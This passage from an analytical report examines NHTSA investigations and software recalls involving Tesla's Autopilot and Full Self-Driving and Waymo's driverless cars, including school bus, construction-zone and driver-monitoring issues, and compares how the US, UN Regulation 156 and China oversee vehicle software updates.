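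### Slippery roads and accidental overrides

In the low-traction crashes, the car usually lost its grip on a wet road, left its lane almost at once and hit a barrier or some other object. Tesla advised against using Autopilot in such conditions, but drivers could still use it. Of the three groups, this is the weakest evidence against Autopilot, because people also skid on wet roads without automation and NHTSA gives no figure for how often.

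The accidental overrides reveal more about the design. Autopilot combined Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane, with Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which managed its speed. Turning the wheel hard enough switched off Autosteer but not the cruise control. If the driver missed the change, the car kept its speed with nobody steering it. In 43 of the 55 cases from the first round, the crash came less than five seconds after the override. At 70 mph, a car pointing one degree off course drifts 2.7 metres sideways in five seconds, enough to take it out of its lane.

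NHTSA blamed these crashes on driver inattention combined with the system's design. However, the driver had at least been touching the wheel, which a steering-wheel check would have counted as a sign of attention.

### Weak checks on a permissive system

NHTSA also asked other makers of Level 2 systems for data and tested their cars on the road. It compared where the systems would operate, how easily drivers could switch them on, how the systems responded to obstacles and kept drivers engaged, and what the makers called them. It concluded that Tesla was "an industry outlier".

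Autopilot differed most clearly from other makes' systems in how it handled steering. When a driver nudged the wheel, the other systems paused lane centring and then resumed it automatically. Autopilot resisted the nudge, and if the driver persisted, Autosteer shut off. This gave drivers a reason to leave the wheel alone, although making small corrections is one way a person stays involved in driving.

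NHTSA's central finding was a mismatch between Autopilot's weak driver engagement and its permissive operation. Autopilot was easy to switch on and steered firmly, which encouraged drivers to trust it, but its checks on their attention were easy to satisfy. Either trait might be tolerable alone, since a maker can monitor drivers strictly and let its system operate more widely, or monitor them loosely and confine it to roads with few surprises. Tesla could have addressed either trait, and in the recall it filed in December 2023, it chose to strengthen the warnings and show drivers more clearly which features were on. On the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened a recall query to test that remedy.

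NHTSA did not name or score other makers in its summary, so outsiders cannot check how large the gap was between Autopilot and the other makers' systems. The agency also avoided ranking companies by crash counts alone, partly because companies learn of crashes in different ways. A system can be better than Autopilot and still fail, as BlueCruise did when it classified two inattentive drivers as attentive.

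### Tesla's argument that the driver is responsible

Tesla responds to such criticism by saying that the driver is in charge. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), on Full Self-Driving, states that with every Level 2 feature the driver is responsible for the vehicle and "must constantly supervise the feature". Customers agree to this before they first use the feature.

The argument has some merit. NHTSA's visibility figures imply that many of these drivers would have avoided a crash by following Tesla's instructions. A driver who ignores clear instructions bears some of the blame, regardless of how the car is designed.

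A driver's fault does not rule out a defect, because defect law counts foreseeable abuse as part of normal operation. By September 2017 the NTSB had found that Autopilot's design allowed long periods of inattention and had asked Tesla for a better way to sense whether drivers were engaged. Every crash in NHTSA's review happened after that, so Tesla had good reason to expect such inattention. NHTSA also found that drivers had crashed while meeting Tesla's own criteria for engagement, which makes it hard to blame them for inattention that Tesla's check failed to detect.

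NHTSA concluded that foreseeable misuse had played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes. Tesla partly agreed in its recall filing, accepting that Autopilot's controls might not be sufficient to prevent misuse. Tesla's agreement with its customers also does not apply to bystanders, such as the child in North Carolina, who had not accepted any terms of use.

Tesla's public statements have since made misuse even easier to foresee. When a user of Full Self-Driving asked on X about texting at the wheel, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA quotes the exchange and asks Tesla to list every form of misuse it considered when developing the system. The agency had already objected in 2025 to wording that recommended engaging the system when the driver might not be able to supervise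 it continuously.

### Full Self-Driving and the programmed rolling stop

Full Self-Driving (FSD) extends driver assistance to city streets, where the car must also handle junctions, traffic lights and stop signs. It remains a Level 2 system, which Tesla first labelled "Beta", the software industry's word for a version still being tested, and later "Supervised".

On October 20, 2020, Tesla sent a limited group of early-access customers an update that introduced "rolling stops", which let a car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph without halting, as many human drivers do. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for the function: the driver had enabled the setting, the car was approaching an all-way stop, it was traveling below 5.6 mph, every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, visibility was sufficient, the car detected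 no relevant moving vehicles nearby, and it detected no pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

Tesla had plainly considered the danger before it released the feature, and had decided that breaking a traffic law was acceptable under conditions it chose itself. The seven safeguards were less independent than they appear. If the cameras missed a cyclist, the software would treat the condition about cyclists as met, and the car would roll through the intersection.

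The function was in use for 15 months. Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022. The day after the second meeting, it decided to disable the function, and it recalled 53,822 cars. The company knew of no crashes or injuries, and Musk said that "there were no safety issues", according to Insurance Journal (2022). The absence of known crashes counts in Tesla's favour, but NHTSA does not have to wait for a crash when the cause of a hazard is known.

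A year later, on January 25, 2023, the agency told Tesla of concerns about how FSD Beta behaved in four situations and asked for another recall. Tesla agreed on February 7 "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". The recall covered 362,758 cars, almost seven times as many as the earlier one. Tesla had found 18 warranty claims that might be related, but no injuries or deaths.

Tesla's *Recall Remedy Description from Vehicle Software Release Notes for 2022.45.10* explains what the update changed.

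- **Yellow lights.** The cars could drive through a light that had been yellow for some time. The new software weighed how hard the car would have to brake against how far it would get before the light turned red.
- **Stop signs.** NHTSA was concerned about how long the cars stayed still at some stop signs. Tesla altered how they slowed down on the approach.
- **Speed limits.** The cars could adjust too slowly when the limit changed. They now responded to signs earlier, and drivers could no longer set a fixed margin above the limit, only a percentage.
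- **Turn lanes.** The cars could go straight on from a lane reserved for turning. Tesla kept this manoeuvre but had the software treat it as a lane change, with the indicator on.

The last change affected how the car alerted other drivers to the manoeuvre, but the car could still perform it. Two and a half years later, a new investigation covered cars going straight on from turn-only lanes.

### Traffic violations and the limits of supervision

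NHTSA opened that investigation, PE25012, in October 2025 to cover about 2.9 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) counts 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people and killed nobody. Some complaints alleged more than one kind of violation, so the following counts overlap. Red lights were involved in 25 reports. Another 22 involved driving into opposing lanes, crossing double yellow lines or trying to turn the wrong way into a road, and 11 involved going straight from a turn-only lane or turning from a through lane. NHTSA has not said whether the turn-lane cases stem from the behaviour that Tesla modified in 2023.

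Owners' complaints were the source of 44 of the 58 incidents, compared with only 12 of the 467 crashes in the Autopilot case. A car that runs a red light without hitting anything does not trigger a crash report, so NHTSA learns of it only if the driver complains or a journalist writes about it. The real number of violations could be much higher, but the complaints are allegations that the agency has not yet verified.

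Six of the red-light incidents were crashes with other vehicles. In at least some of these, the Tesla came to a complete stop, then drove off while the light was still red. Several incidents took place at a single junction in Joppa, Maryland, which investigators took as a sign that the fault might be repeatable. Tesla has since acted to address the problem at that junction, but the software might still fail at similar ones.

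PE25012 also raises a harder question for Tesla than the Autopilot case did. Many Autopilot drivers had failed to watch a hazard that was visible for several seconds. With FSD, the car itself may create the hazard without warning. NHTSA wants to know whether such actions "forestall the driver's supervision", meaning that even an attentive driver could not step in. If a car moves into the opposing lane at 45 mph while another approaches at the same speed, the gap shrinks by about 60 metres in the 1.5 seconds it takes the driver to react. Before reacting, the driver must also realise that the car is making a mistake rather than steering around something.

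Tesla's position is stronger in other situations. A car pulling away gently from a red light is still moving slowly 1.5 seconds later, and a driver who is watching can stop it within a few metres. Whether an attentive driver could intervene probably depends on the type of violation, and NHTSA has asked Tesla to assess this for each crash.

That question comes from NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent in December 2025. By then the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports. NHTSA also asked Tesla how the company decides that a feature no longer needs the "beta" label, and what engineering grounds it had for releasing beta features on public roads. Tesla's reply would be unusually direct evidence about the practice of releasing early and learning from users.

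Tesla's answers have been slow to arrive. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) records Tesla's explanation that a keyword search had left 8,313 records to check by hand, at about 300 a day, and that it was also answering two other large requests from the agency. NHTSA granted a fourth extension on March 20, 2026. The case appears to have still been a preliminary evaluation in early December 2026, 14 months after it opened and well past the eight-month target.

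### Cars that cannot tell when they cannot see

The other open case concerns glare, fog and airborne dust. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. Cameras lose information in sun glare or fog, so Tesla sent its cars a degradation detection system. This software was meant to detect when the view was too poor and warn the driver.

NHTSA's questions to Tesla indicate roughly how FSD responds to an obstruction. The software checks the camera images for signs of one and produces a confidence value. If the value passes a threshold, the car alerts the driver. Depending on the condition and its severity, FSD may then keep driving or hand back control. The driver has to notice the alert, find the danger and act before the car reaches it.

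According to NHTSA, in the nine crashes it has counted, one of them fatal, the system either did not detect the poor visibility or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. At 70 mph, an alert one second before impact leaves 31 metres, but the car covers 47 metres before the driver reacts. In the additional crashes that investigators found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

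This also weakens the argument from driver responsibility. A driver who sees fog or low sun cannot tell how much of the road the cameras are detecting. If the car shows no alert, the driver may reasonably assume that the system still works in those conditions.

The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023. Tesla reported it under the Standing General Order on June 27, 2024, and began developing an improved detector the next day. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had received it, though it would not necessarily have prevented them.

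NHTSA has not published the reasons for the low figure, but the way the detector works suggests some. An update of this kind helps only if the software detects the problem several seconds ahead and gets the driver's attention. Glare can hide one car while the rest of the image looks normal, and a dust cloud can leave too little time for any alert. Setting the detection threshold low will make the car warn drivers on many harmless sunny days, and they may learn to ignore it, but setting it high will make the software miss real cases. NHTSA has asked Tesla how often the detector makes each kind of error, and whether changes meant to reduce needless slowing made it miss more hazards.

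In 2024 Tesla also made the "FSD Degraded" alert less conspicuous by changing its colour from red to yellow and removing the chime. The agency wants to see what testing supported that decision. It has also asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras. The title is suggestive but does not establish what the engineers had concluded.

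In April 2025, Tesla told investors that a technique called "direct photon-counting" eliminated the effect of glare on its cameras. Almost a year later, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed its update or which cars had it.

Needless braking, the opposite error, has proved less serious in Teslas. NHTSA opened an investigation of unexpected braking in 2022 and closed it in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Uber and Ford had both accepted missed hazards to avoid false alarms. The Tesla result does not prove them wrong, since other cars may brake harder, but it is a reason to ask for evidence when a company makes that tradeoff.

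When NHTSA upgraded the visibility case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, in March 2026, the number of vehicles covered rose from 2.4 million to 3.2 million. The new total includes 2025 and 2026 models, so the fleet had kept growing during the investigation. NHTSA also narrowed the alleged defect. In 2024 the agency described it as a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility, but now describes it as a failure to detect reduced visibility and warn the driver. Tesla might therefore be able to satisfy the agency with better alerts, without restricting where or when FSD operates.

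Upgrading an investigation to an engineering analysis is not a finding of defect, and NHTSA sometimes closes a case after a company changes its software. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that it did so in April 2026 for a Tesla feature that moves the car remotely. In the visibility case, investigators are examining six more incidents. Tesla's answers to the July 2026 questions were due on August 12, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until late September for some of them. There appears to have been no recall or closure by early December, and the 18-month target for an engineering analysis runs to September 2027.

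## Recalls fixed by software update, and what happened next

A remote software remedy may miss some of the cars, leave the hazard in place, or introduce a new fault. Installation is easy to check because a connected car transmits its software version. Finding out whether the hazard is gone takes months of ordinary driving, and a new fault may appear in behaviour that had worked well and that nobody was monitoring.

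### Autopilot: an update on nearly every car

Tesla's December 2023 Autopilot recall reached almost every affected car. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), Tesla had remedied 1,821,966 of 2,031,220 cars (90%) by the first quarter of 2024 and 98% by the end of that year. By the end of 2025 it had remedied 2,007,492, leaving 23,728. If the recall had required a new part, it would have depended on two million owners making an appointment.

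Those totals count cars and don't measure how the software affected drivers. Tesla had made the visual alerts more prominent, simplified turning Autosteer on and off, and added checks when drivers used it outside controlled-access highways or near traffic lights and stop signs. Drivers who repeatedly failed to show they were paying attention would lose access to Autosteer. Tesla did not restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for, so the remedy worked only if it changed drivers' habits.

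NHTSA had doubts about the remedy within months. On April 25, 2024, it opened a recall query, RQ24009, because it had counted 20 crashes since the remedy, all belonging to the three kinds on which it had based its case against Autopilot, and because its preliminary tests of updated cars had raised concerns (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024).

The 20 crashes are limited evidence against the update. NHTSA recorded no injuries in them and gave no figure for miles driven on Autopilot before and after the update, so the crash rate may have fallen. The crashes do show that the update did not end the pattern, though better warnings were never likely to end it. The tests are more direct evidence of whether the update worked, but the agency has not published their details.

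NHTSA's other two reasons were that part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in and that a driver could readily reverse it, as Tesla had told the agency. This is an odd way to address misuse, since the drivers most inclined to misuse Autopilot are probably the least likely to choose a stricter setting. The quarterly totals don't show how many owners opted in.

Tesla had also sent out other updates that seemed to address the same concerns without making them part of the recall, and NHTSA wanted to know why. The company can make a change outside a recall without the public description and progress reports that come with a recall. The extra updates also make the recall harder to evaluate, because if crashes fall, nobody outside Tesla can tell which change was responsible.

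NHTSA had raised this objection before. In September 2021, a few weeks after the agency began investigating Autopilot crashes at emergency scenes, Tesla sent cars an update meant to detect flashing emergency lights in the dark. On October 12, NHTSA wrote to ask why Tesla had not filed a recall for the update. Tesla could have argued that the update improved a car that was never defective, since the driver was supposed to see the fire engine anyway. But Tesla had aimed the update at exactly the situation under investigation, which made it look much like a remedy. The Autopilot recall came 26 months after the letter.

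NHTSA does not appear to have published a result of RQ24009 by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening it. The cars will have received many later software versions since then, so most of these owners are no longer using the remedy that NHTSA set out to judge.

### A routine release and the stopped school bus

Waymo's recalls are easier to follow than Tesla's because Waymo owns all of its cars, no driver's habits complicate the result, and the company must give NHTSA a dated account of what it knew. The fullest of these accounts concerns school buses. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and stay stopped until the signals end. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars often stopped correctly but then drove off too soon.

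Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had long programmed its cars to move if they were blocking "priority vehicles", including city buses and school buses. A software release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus, apply the older rule, and pull away while the bus's lights were still flashing.

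This regression was hard to foresee from the change itself. Waymo's engineers had altered the predictions that the rule about priority vehicles depended on, but not the rule itself, which had caused no known trouble of this kind. A test of the prediction software alone could have shown better results overall. To catch the fault, Waymo needed to run the whole system in a scene with a stopped school bus for long enough that the car moved off again. Waymo did not say in the filing which tests it ran before the release.

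Most of the dates below come from the filing. The rest come from NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a letter from the school district that NHTSA posted (Austin ISD, 2025), and an email to Waymo from the head of NHTSA's defects office (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | The August 20 release reaches most of the fleet |
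| September 22 | First known case: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation after a news report from Atlanta |
| October | Waymo's engineers study a rise in such events and identify the fault |
| October 30 | Waymo's Field Safety Committee orders a hotfix, a repair outside the normal release schedule |
| November 5 | Waymo begins installing it and assures Austin's schools that updates are in place |
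| November 14 | Last of the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault |
| November 17 | Every affected car has the hotfix |
| November 20 | Austin's school district tells Waymo that it has recorded 19 violations |
| November 24 | NHTSA asks Waymo whether it has a fix and plans a recall |
| December 2 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

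Waymo finished repairing its fleet eight weeks after the first known case and 18 days after deciding to make the repair. Few mechanical recalls could match that speed. Waymo also found the September 22 case through its own monitoring rather than from a police citation.

The cars still posed a risk during those eight weeks. Waymo said there had been no collisions and the sensors for detecting pedestrians had kept working as the cars passed the buses. In the Atlanta case that prompted the investigation, a car with no one supervising it drove around the front of a bus, close to children who were getting off, and then along its other side. NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and concluded that earlier incidents were likely.

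The school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during the hours when children ride the buses. Waymo refused. It said its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It also said the November updates had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, FOX 7 Austin reported in *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars illegally passing school buses*.

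By then there was evidence against the first of those claims. On December 1, two weeks after the hotfix had reached every car, a Waymo in Austin passed a school bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. A school district official told Fox Business that the programming changes had not resolved the problem (*US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*). The next day Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall whose remedy was the software already on the cars.

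In December, Waymo and the district tested the cars for four hours with seven real buses. More violations followed, and School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* gives the district's total as 24 by mid-January 2026.

### The remote assistant who answered "No"

One of the January cases, described in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), had a different cause. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, an empty Waymo in Austin was travelling towards a school bus that was loading children on the other side of an undivided road. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, the staff who advise the cars from a distance. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while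 its stop arms were still out.

The hotfix could not have prevented this incident. Waymo had repaired the software that caused a waiting car to move out of a bus's way, but this car moved because a person gave it a wrong answer. Both faults endanger a child crossing the road in the same way, so a recall remedy can fix one cause as designed and still leave the hazard in place.

The design also let one remote worker undo the car's correct decision to stop. Waiting a little longer would have done almost no harm. A safer arrangement might require two signs that the bus has finished loading, such as the agent's answer and retracted stop arms. Six weeks earlier, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) had asked Waymo to explain the part that remote staff played when a car decided whether to pass a school bus.

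The same scene offers some support for Waymo's comparison with human drivers, since people were driving five of the six vehicles that passed the bus. Waymo's Safety Board had looked at how often human drivers do this before it decided on the recall. But unlike one driver's mistake, a software fault can repeat wherever the fleet meets the same situation. The comparison also does little to answer the legal question of whether the remedy worked.

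The NTSB opened its investigation on January 23, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). The investigation covers the January 12 case and similar ones in Austin, and the board intends to issue recommendations.

### How many violations followed the fix

All 19 of Austin's school bus violations came before Waymo finished installing the hotfix. The school district's videos of them run from August 19 to November 14, 2025, as FOX 7 Austin reported in *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Five came after Waymo's reassuring letter of November 5, while the rollout was still under way. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) wrongly puts all 19 after the update.

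In a document dated November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after November 17, 2025, but that the agency has kept the total confidential.

If NHTSA's count includes the 12 citations in Waymo's recall filing, all from before November 17, then at least 13 must have come after that date to make up a majority. Austin accounted for about five of those by mid-January.

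The fact that most incidents came after the fix does not mean the cars got worse, because the known fault had been on the road for only about two months before the hotfix was complete, while NHTSA could count later incidents for most of a year, in a growing fleet. Figures from Austin's school district suggest some improvement. The district had been recording 1.5 violations a week, then recorded five in about eight weeks that included the Thanksgiving and winter holidays, or a little under one per week of school. These numbers are too small to be strong evidence, but they are consistent with a fix that removed one of several causes.

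Some of the other causes may have been older than the August release. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, all dated September 25 or later, while Austin had counted 19 violations since the start of term. Atlanta's public schools recorded six more, according to Bot Mutiny. Some of these violations may have happened before the cars involved received the release that Waymo blamed, in which case the hotfix was not designed to fix what caused them.

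Waymo says that it has significantly improved how its vehicles behave around school buses and has received no citations since March 2026. If so, the later software may have worked where the hotfix did not. But violations can go uncited, as the September 22 case did, and may leave no evidence if the bus has no camera. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA will now assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. A recall query can lead to a demand for another recall, but opening one does not mean that NHTSA has found that the remedy failed.

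### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began offering public rides on freeways in November 2025. On April 11 and 19, 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed how it tracked closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

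The company gave two causes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it first filed on June 17. The system sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and at other times gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second cause resembles the school bus fault, because in both cases a sensible rule, such as keeping clear of a hazard or letting a bus through, outranked a more important one. Engineers can correct the ranking once they know of the conflict, but a busy road can produce conflicts they have not anticipated.

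Waymo dated the affected systems back to March 2022, so the construction fault, unlike the school bus fault, did not come from a recent release. It had apparently been there all along, and selling freeway rides exposed many more cars to it. A Waymo spokesperson quoted in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) said the cars had driven on California highways for years before the public rides began, but that experience evidently did not prepare the system for a coned-off lane.

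The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo began installing the remedy on June 16, started returning to freeways on June 25 and finished installation by June 29. In the amended filing that NHTSA published in July, Waymo said the new software recognised construction zones better, slowed the car when it might be in one, and ranked them above other freeway hazards. Waymo had also changed its operations to identify planned works in advance and give a car more remote help if it entered them anyway. This remedy was broader than the school bus hotfix because it included a backup in case the first safeguard failed.

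The fix held for about three months, as far as public reports show. Waymo recorded at least eight more incidents between October 1 and November 6, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). On November 6, the company updated its software so its cars would encounter closed lanes less often. A few days later, three Waymos entered freeway lanes that workers had coned off for construction.

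The incidents involved Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems, but the June recall had covered only the fifth, so some of the cars may not have been included. For those cars, the problem would be a gap in the recall's scope rather than a failure of its remedy, although people working behind the cones faced the same danger in either case.

### California takes the cars off its freeways

On November 11, without waiting for a federal recall query, California's DMV ordered Waymo to stop driverless operations on the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) describes the two events behind the order: three cars entered an active construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic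 on Interstate 280. The DMV said the Burlingame incident happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions".

Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt and no car had hit anything. It also restricted freeway driving in its other markets while it evaluated the cars' performance. It may still carry passengers on surface streets in California, and Paoletto reports that it plans to keep testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car.

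After the June recall, Waymo decided for itself when the software was good enough for its cars to return to freeways. The order reversed the usual sequence by requiring Waymo to first give the DMV sufficient evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. California could require this because Waymo needs a state permit.

Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that both covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes. According to The Machine Record, an online register of incidents, Waymo was still developing a remedy for it. The other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, and Waymo had reportedly already installed an update to fix this.

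Like the school bus cases, the recall for hand signals involved cars that stopped and then left too early. Such a car has recognised the situation, at least in part, but misjudged when it ends. Waymo's tests could have missed this error if they mostly checked whether a car stopped, but the company has not published enough about the tests to tell.

### Fixes that ended an investigation

Some remote fixes have gone well, and Tesla's power steering recall is a simple example. NHTSA investigated reports that 2023 Model 3 and Model Y cars could lose power steering. Tesla traced the failures to electrical overload on a circuit board, which could make the wheel harder to turn after a stop. In February 2025 it recalled about 376,000 cars. The remedy was a software update it had begun sending out in 2023, and NHTSA closed the investigation after the recall.

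That fault suited a software fix because it had a single physical cause and the steering motor either helps the driver or doesn't. Tesla could therefore count failures in warranty claims and compare cars with and without the update. Even so, owners had the fix for more than a year before they learned from the recall what it was for.

NHTSA's investigation of Smart Summon ended in a similar way. The feature lets an owner move an empty Tesla from a phone, usually in a car park. The agency opened the case in January 2025, covering about 2.6 million cars, after reports that cars using the feature had hit posts and parked vehicles. It closed the case in April 2026 after Tesla had updated the software. The low speed of the cars largely explains the decision, because any errors left after the update would probably only dent a bumper. NHTSA can therefore accept a lower standard of proof than it could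 for cars passing school buses.

Waymo's response to flooded roads shows a different kind of good practice. On faster roads, its cars could slow down for a flooded lane but fail to stop. Waymo did not yet have a permanent software fix when it filed the recall in May 2026. According to NHTSA, however, it had already tightened the weather limits on where the cars could operate and updated their maps, and every affected car had those changes by April 20. The changes reduced the chance that the cars would meet deep water, which they could not yet handle. An operational design domain is meant to restrict cars in this way, but it works only if the maker enforces the limits. Tesla's Autopilot remedy largely left drivers to decide whether to stay within them.

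### Waymo's objection to recall rules

According to Wilson, Waymo has argued that recall procedures do not fit a product that its maker improves continuously. This argument is reasonable, because recall law was developed for parts that break and owners who must bring their cars in. Waymo notes in its filings that it has no owners to notify and no dealers to instruct. In the school bus recall, every car had the repair 23 days before the notice existed, so the notice did not make anyone on the road safer.

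The word "recall" also suggests that the cars have come off the road, when often they have kept driving. A company that monitors its fleet closely will find more faults and file more recalls than a careless one, which could make it look worse. If every meaningful correction needs a legal filing, engineers may be tempted to save up small corrections or describe them as new features.

The timing of Waymo's filings helps to test the objection. The company filed two recalls in 2024, after its cars hit a towed pickup truck and a utility pole. The table covers the recalls it has filed since.

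| Filed | Vehicles | Behaviour | State of the fix at filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hitting gates, chains and similar barriers | Part of a release dated six months earlier |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Driving off from stopped school buses | On every car |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowing but not stopping for flooded lanes | Tighter operating limits in place, permanent fix in development |
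| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entering freeway construction zones | Installation started the day before |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes | In development, freeway driving restricted |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Failing to stay stopped for police hand signals | Reportedly installed |

Waymo's objection is strongest for the two recalls of 2025, because each filing described a problem that the company believed it had already solved. It is weaker for the recalls over floods and closed lanes, where the public learned of a hazard, and of Waymo's interim limits on its cars, before a permanent fix existed.

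The December 2025 recall was filed late but was still useful. Without it, outsiders would probably not know that a routine release had caused cars to drive off while school buses were still stopped, or when Waymo's engineers found out. The recall also let NHTSA compare the incidents with the date Waymo said the fix was complete, and the recall query is based on that comparison. If Waymo had shipped the hotfix as an ordinary improvement, NHTSA would have had no formal remedy to test.

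Regulators could still change the rules to fit the product. They might drop the owner letters for a fleet with a single owner and use a word other than "recall" for a remote fix. They could also require evidence of whether a repair worked, which the present form does not. The school bus filing gives the date Waymo installed the hotfix but includes no target for reducing violations and no date for reporting the results. Waymo receives data from its whole fleet, so providing this evidence would be a modest demand.

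### Checking updates before they reach the road

American regulators examine a software update only after its release, if at all. The European Union and Japan impose some control earlier by applying UN Regulation 156, which took effect in 2021. It requires a carmaker to have an audited system for managing software updates. Before releasing an update, the carmaker must assess and record whether it affects anything the authorities approved when they allowed the vehicle on sale, or any other system the vehicle needs to operate safely. If the update affects the approval, the carmaker must go back to the authority before releasing it.

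China went further in 2025. In February its industry ministry and market regulator told carmakers to register updates with the government before releasing them, and barred them from using updates to conceal defects. In April, after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car with driver assistance, the ministry told carmakers to stop testing driver assistance features on customers through remote updates without approval. The April order directly restricts consumer software culture, which relies heavily on learning from users in the field.

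| | United States | UN Regulation 156 | China since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an update | No federal approval | Maker assesses and records the effects; authority must agree if the approval is affected | Maker registers the update; some changes need approval |
| Main check | Defect investigation and recall | Audit of the maker's update process | Government review of updates, backed by recall law |
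| Main weakness | The public meets the fault first | Relies heavily on the maker's own assessment | May delay urgent fixes |

Waymo's August 2025 release might have passed under either system. The UN rule would have required engineers to ask whether a new prediction method altered other safety-related behaviour. That is the right question, but the same engineers would have answered it, and they could easily have concluded that better predictions made the car safer. In the Chinese system, a government reviewer would have needed to think of testing the car with a stopped school bus. Advance review is good at catching changes that a company has described, but this fault came from an effect that Waymo apparently did not know about.

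Requiring approval in advance can also delay safety fixes. The hotfix took Waymo 18 days from decision to full installation. If Waymo had been required to wait another month for approval, its cars would have kept pulling away from stopped school buses during term time, unless it had taken them off those streets. A rule could address this by treating updates differently according to what they do. A company might be free to narrow a car's operating limits or switch off a feature at once, while an update that lets the car do more, or changes how it predicts other people's behavior, would need wider tests and a gradual release.

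These companies already release software gradually. Waymo installed the hotfix in stages over 12 days, and the August release took about four weeks to reach most of the fleet. A staged release helps only if someone is looking for the right failure between stages and is prepared to stop the rollout. The first known school bus case came on September 22, when most of the fleet already had the August release.

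## Tests of driver monitoring and human supervision

Tesla's Autopilot remedy relied on stronger warnings, which help only if the car can detect that a driver has stopped paying attention. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) explains that a vehicle can only infer attention from behaviour, usually from the driver's hands or eyes. A driver can keep their hands on the wheel or their eyes on the road while thinking about something else.

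### Hands and eyes as proxies

The older method measures turning force, or torque, on the steering wheel. The sensor registers a hand only when the driver moves the wheel slightly, so it can miss a light grip on a straight road. Mueller and colleagues recorded this in 2020 Tesla Model 3s, at a time when Autopilot did not use the cabin camera to monitor drivers. When a reminder stopped at the first stage and video showed the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel before the reminder 52% of the time.

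Autopilot can also register a driver as engaged when they aren't watching the road. Drivers stopped 126 reminders by moving the steering wheel with a knee or another body part, and another 554 by turning a scroll wheel on the steering wheel, neither of which requires looking at the road.

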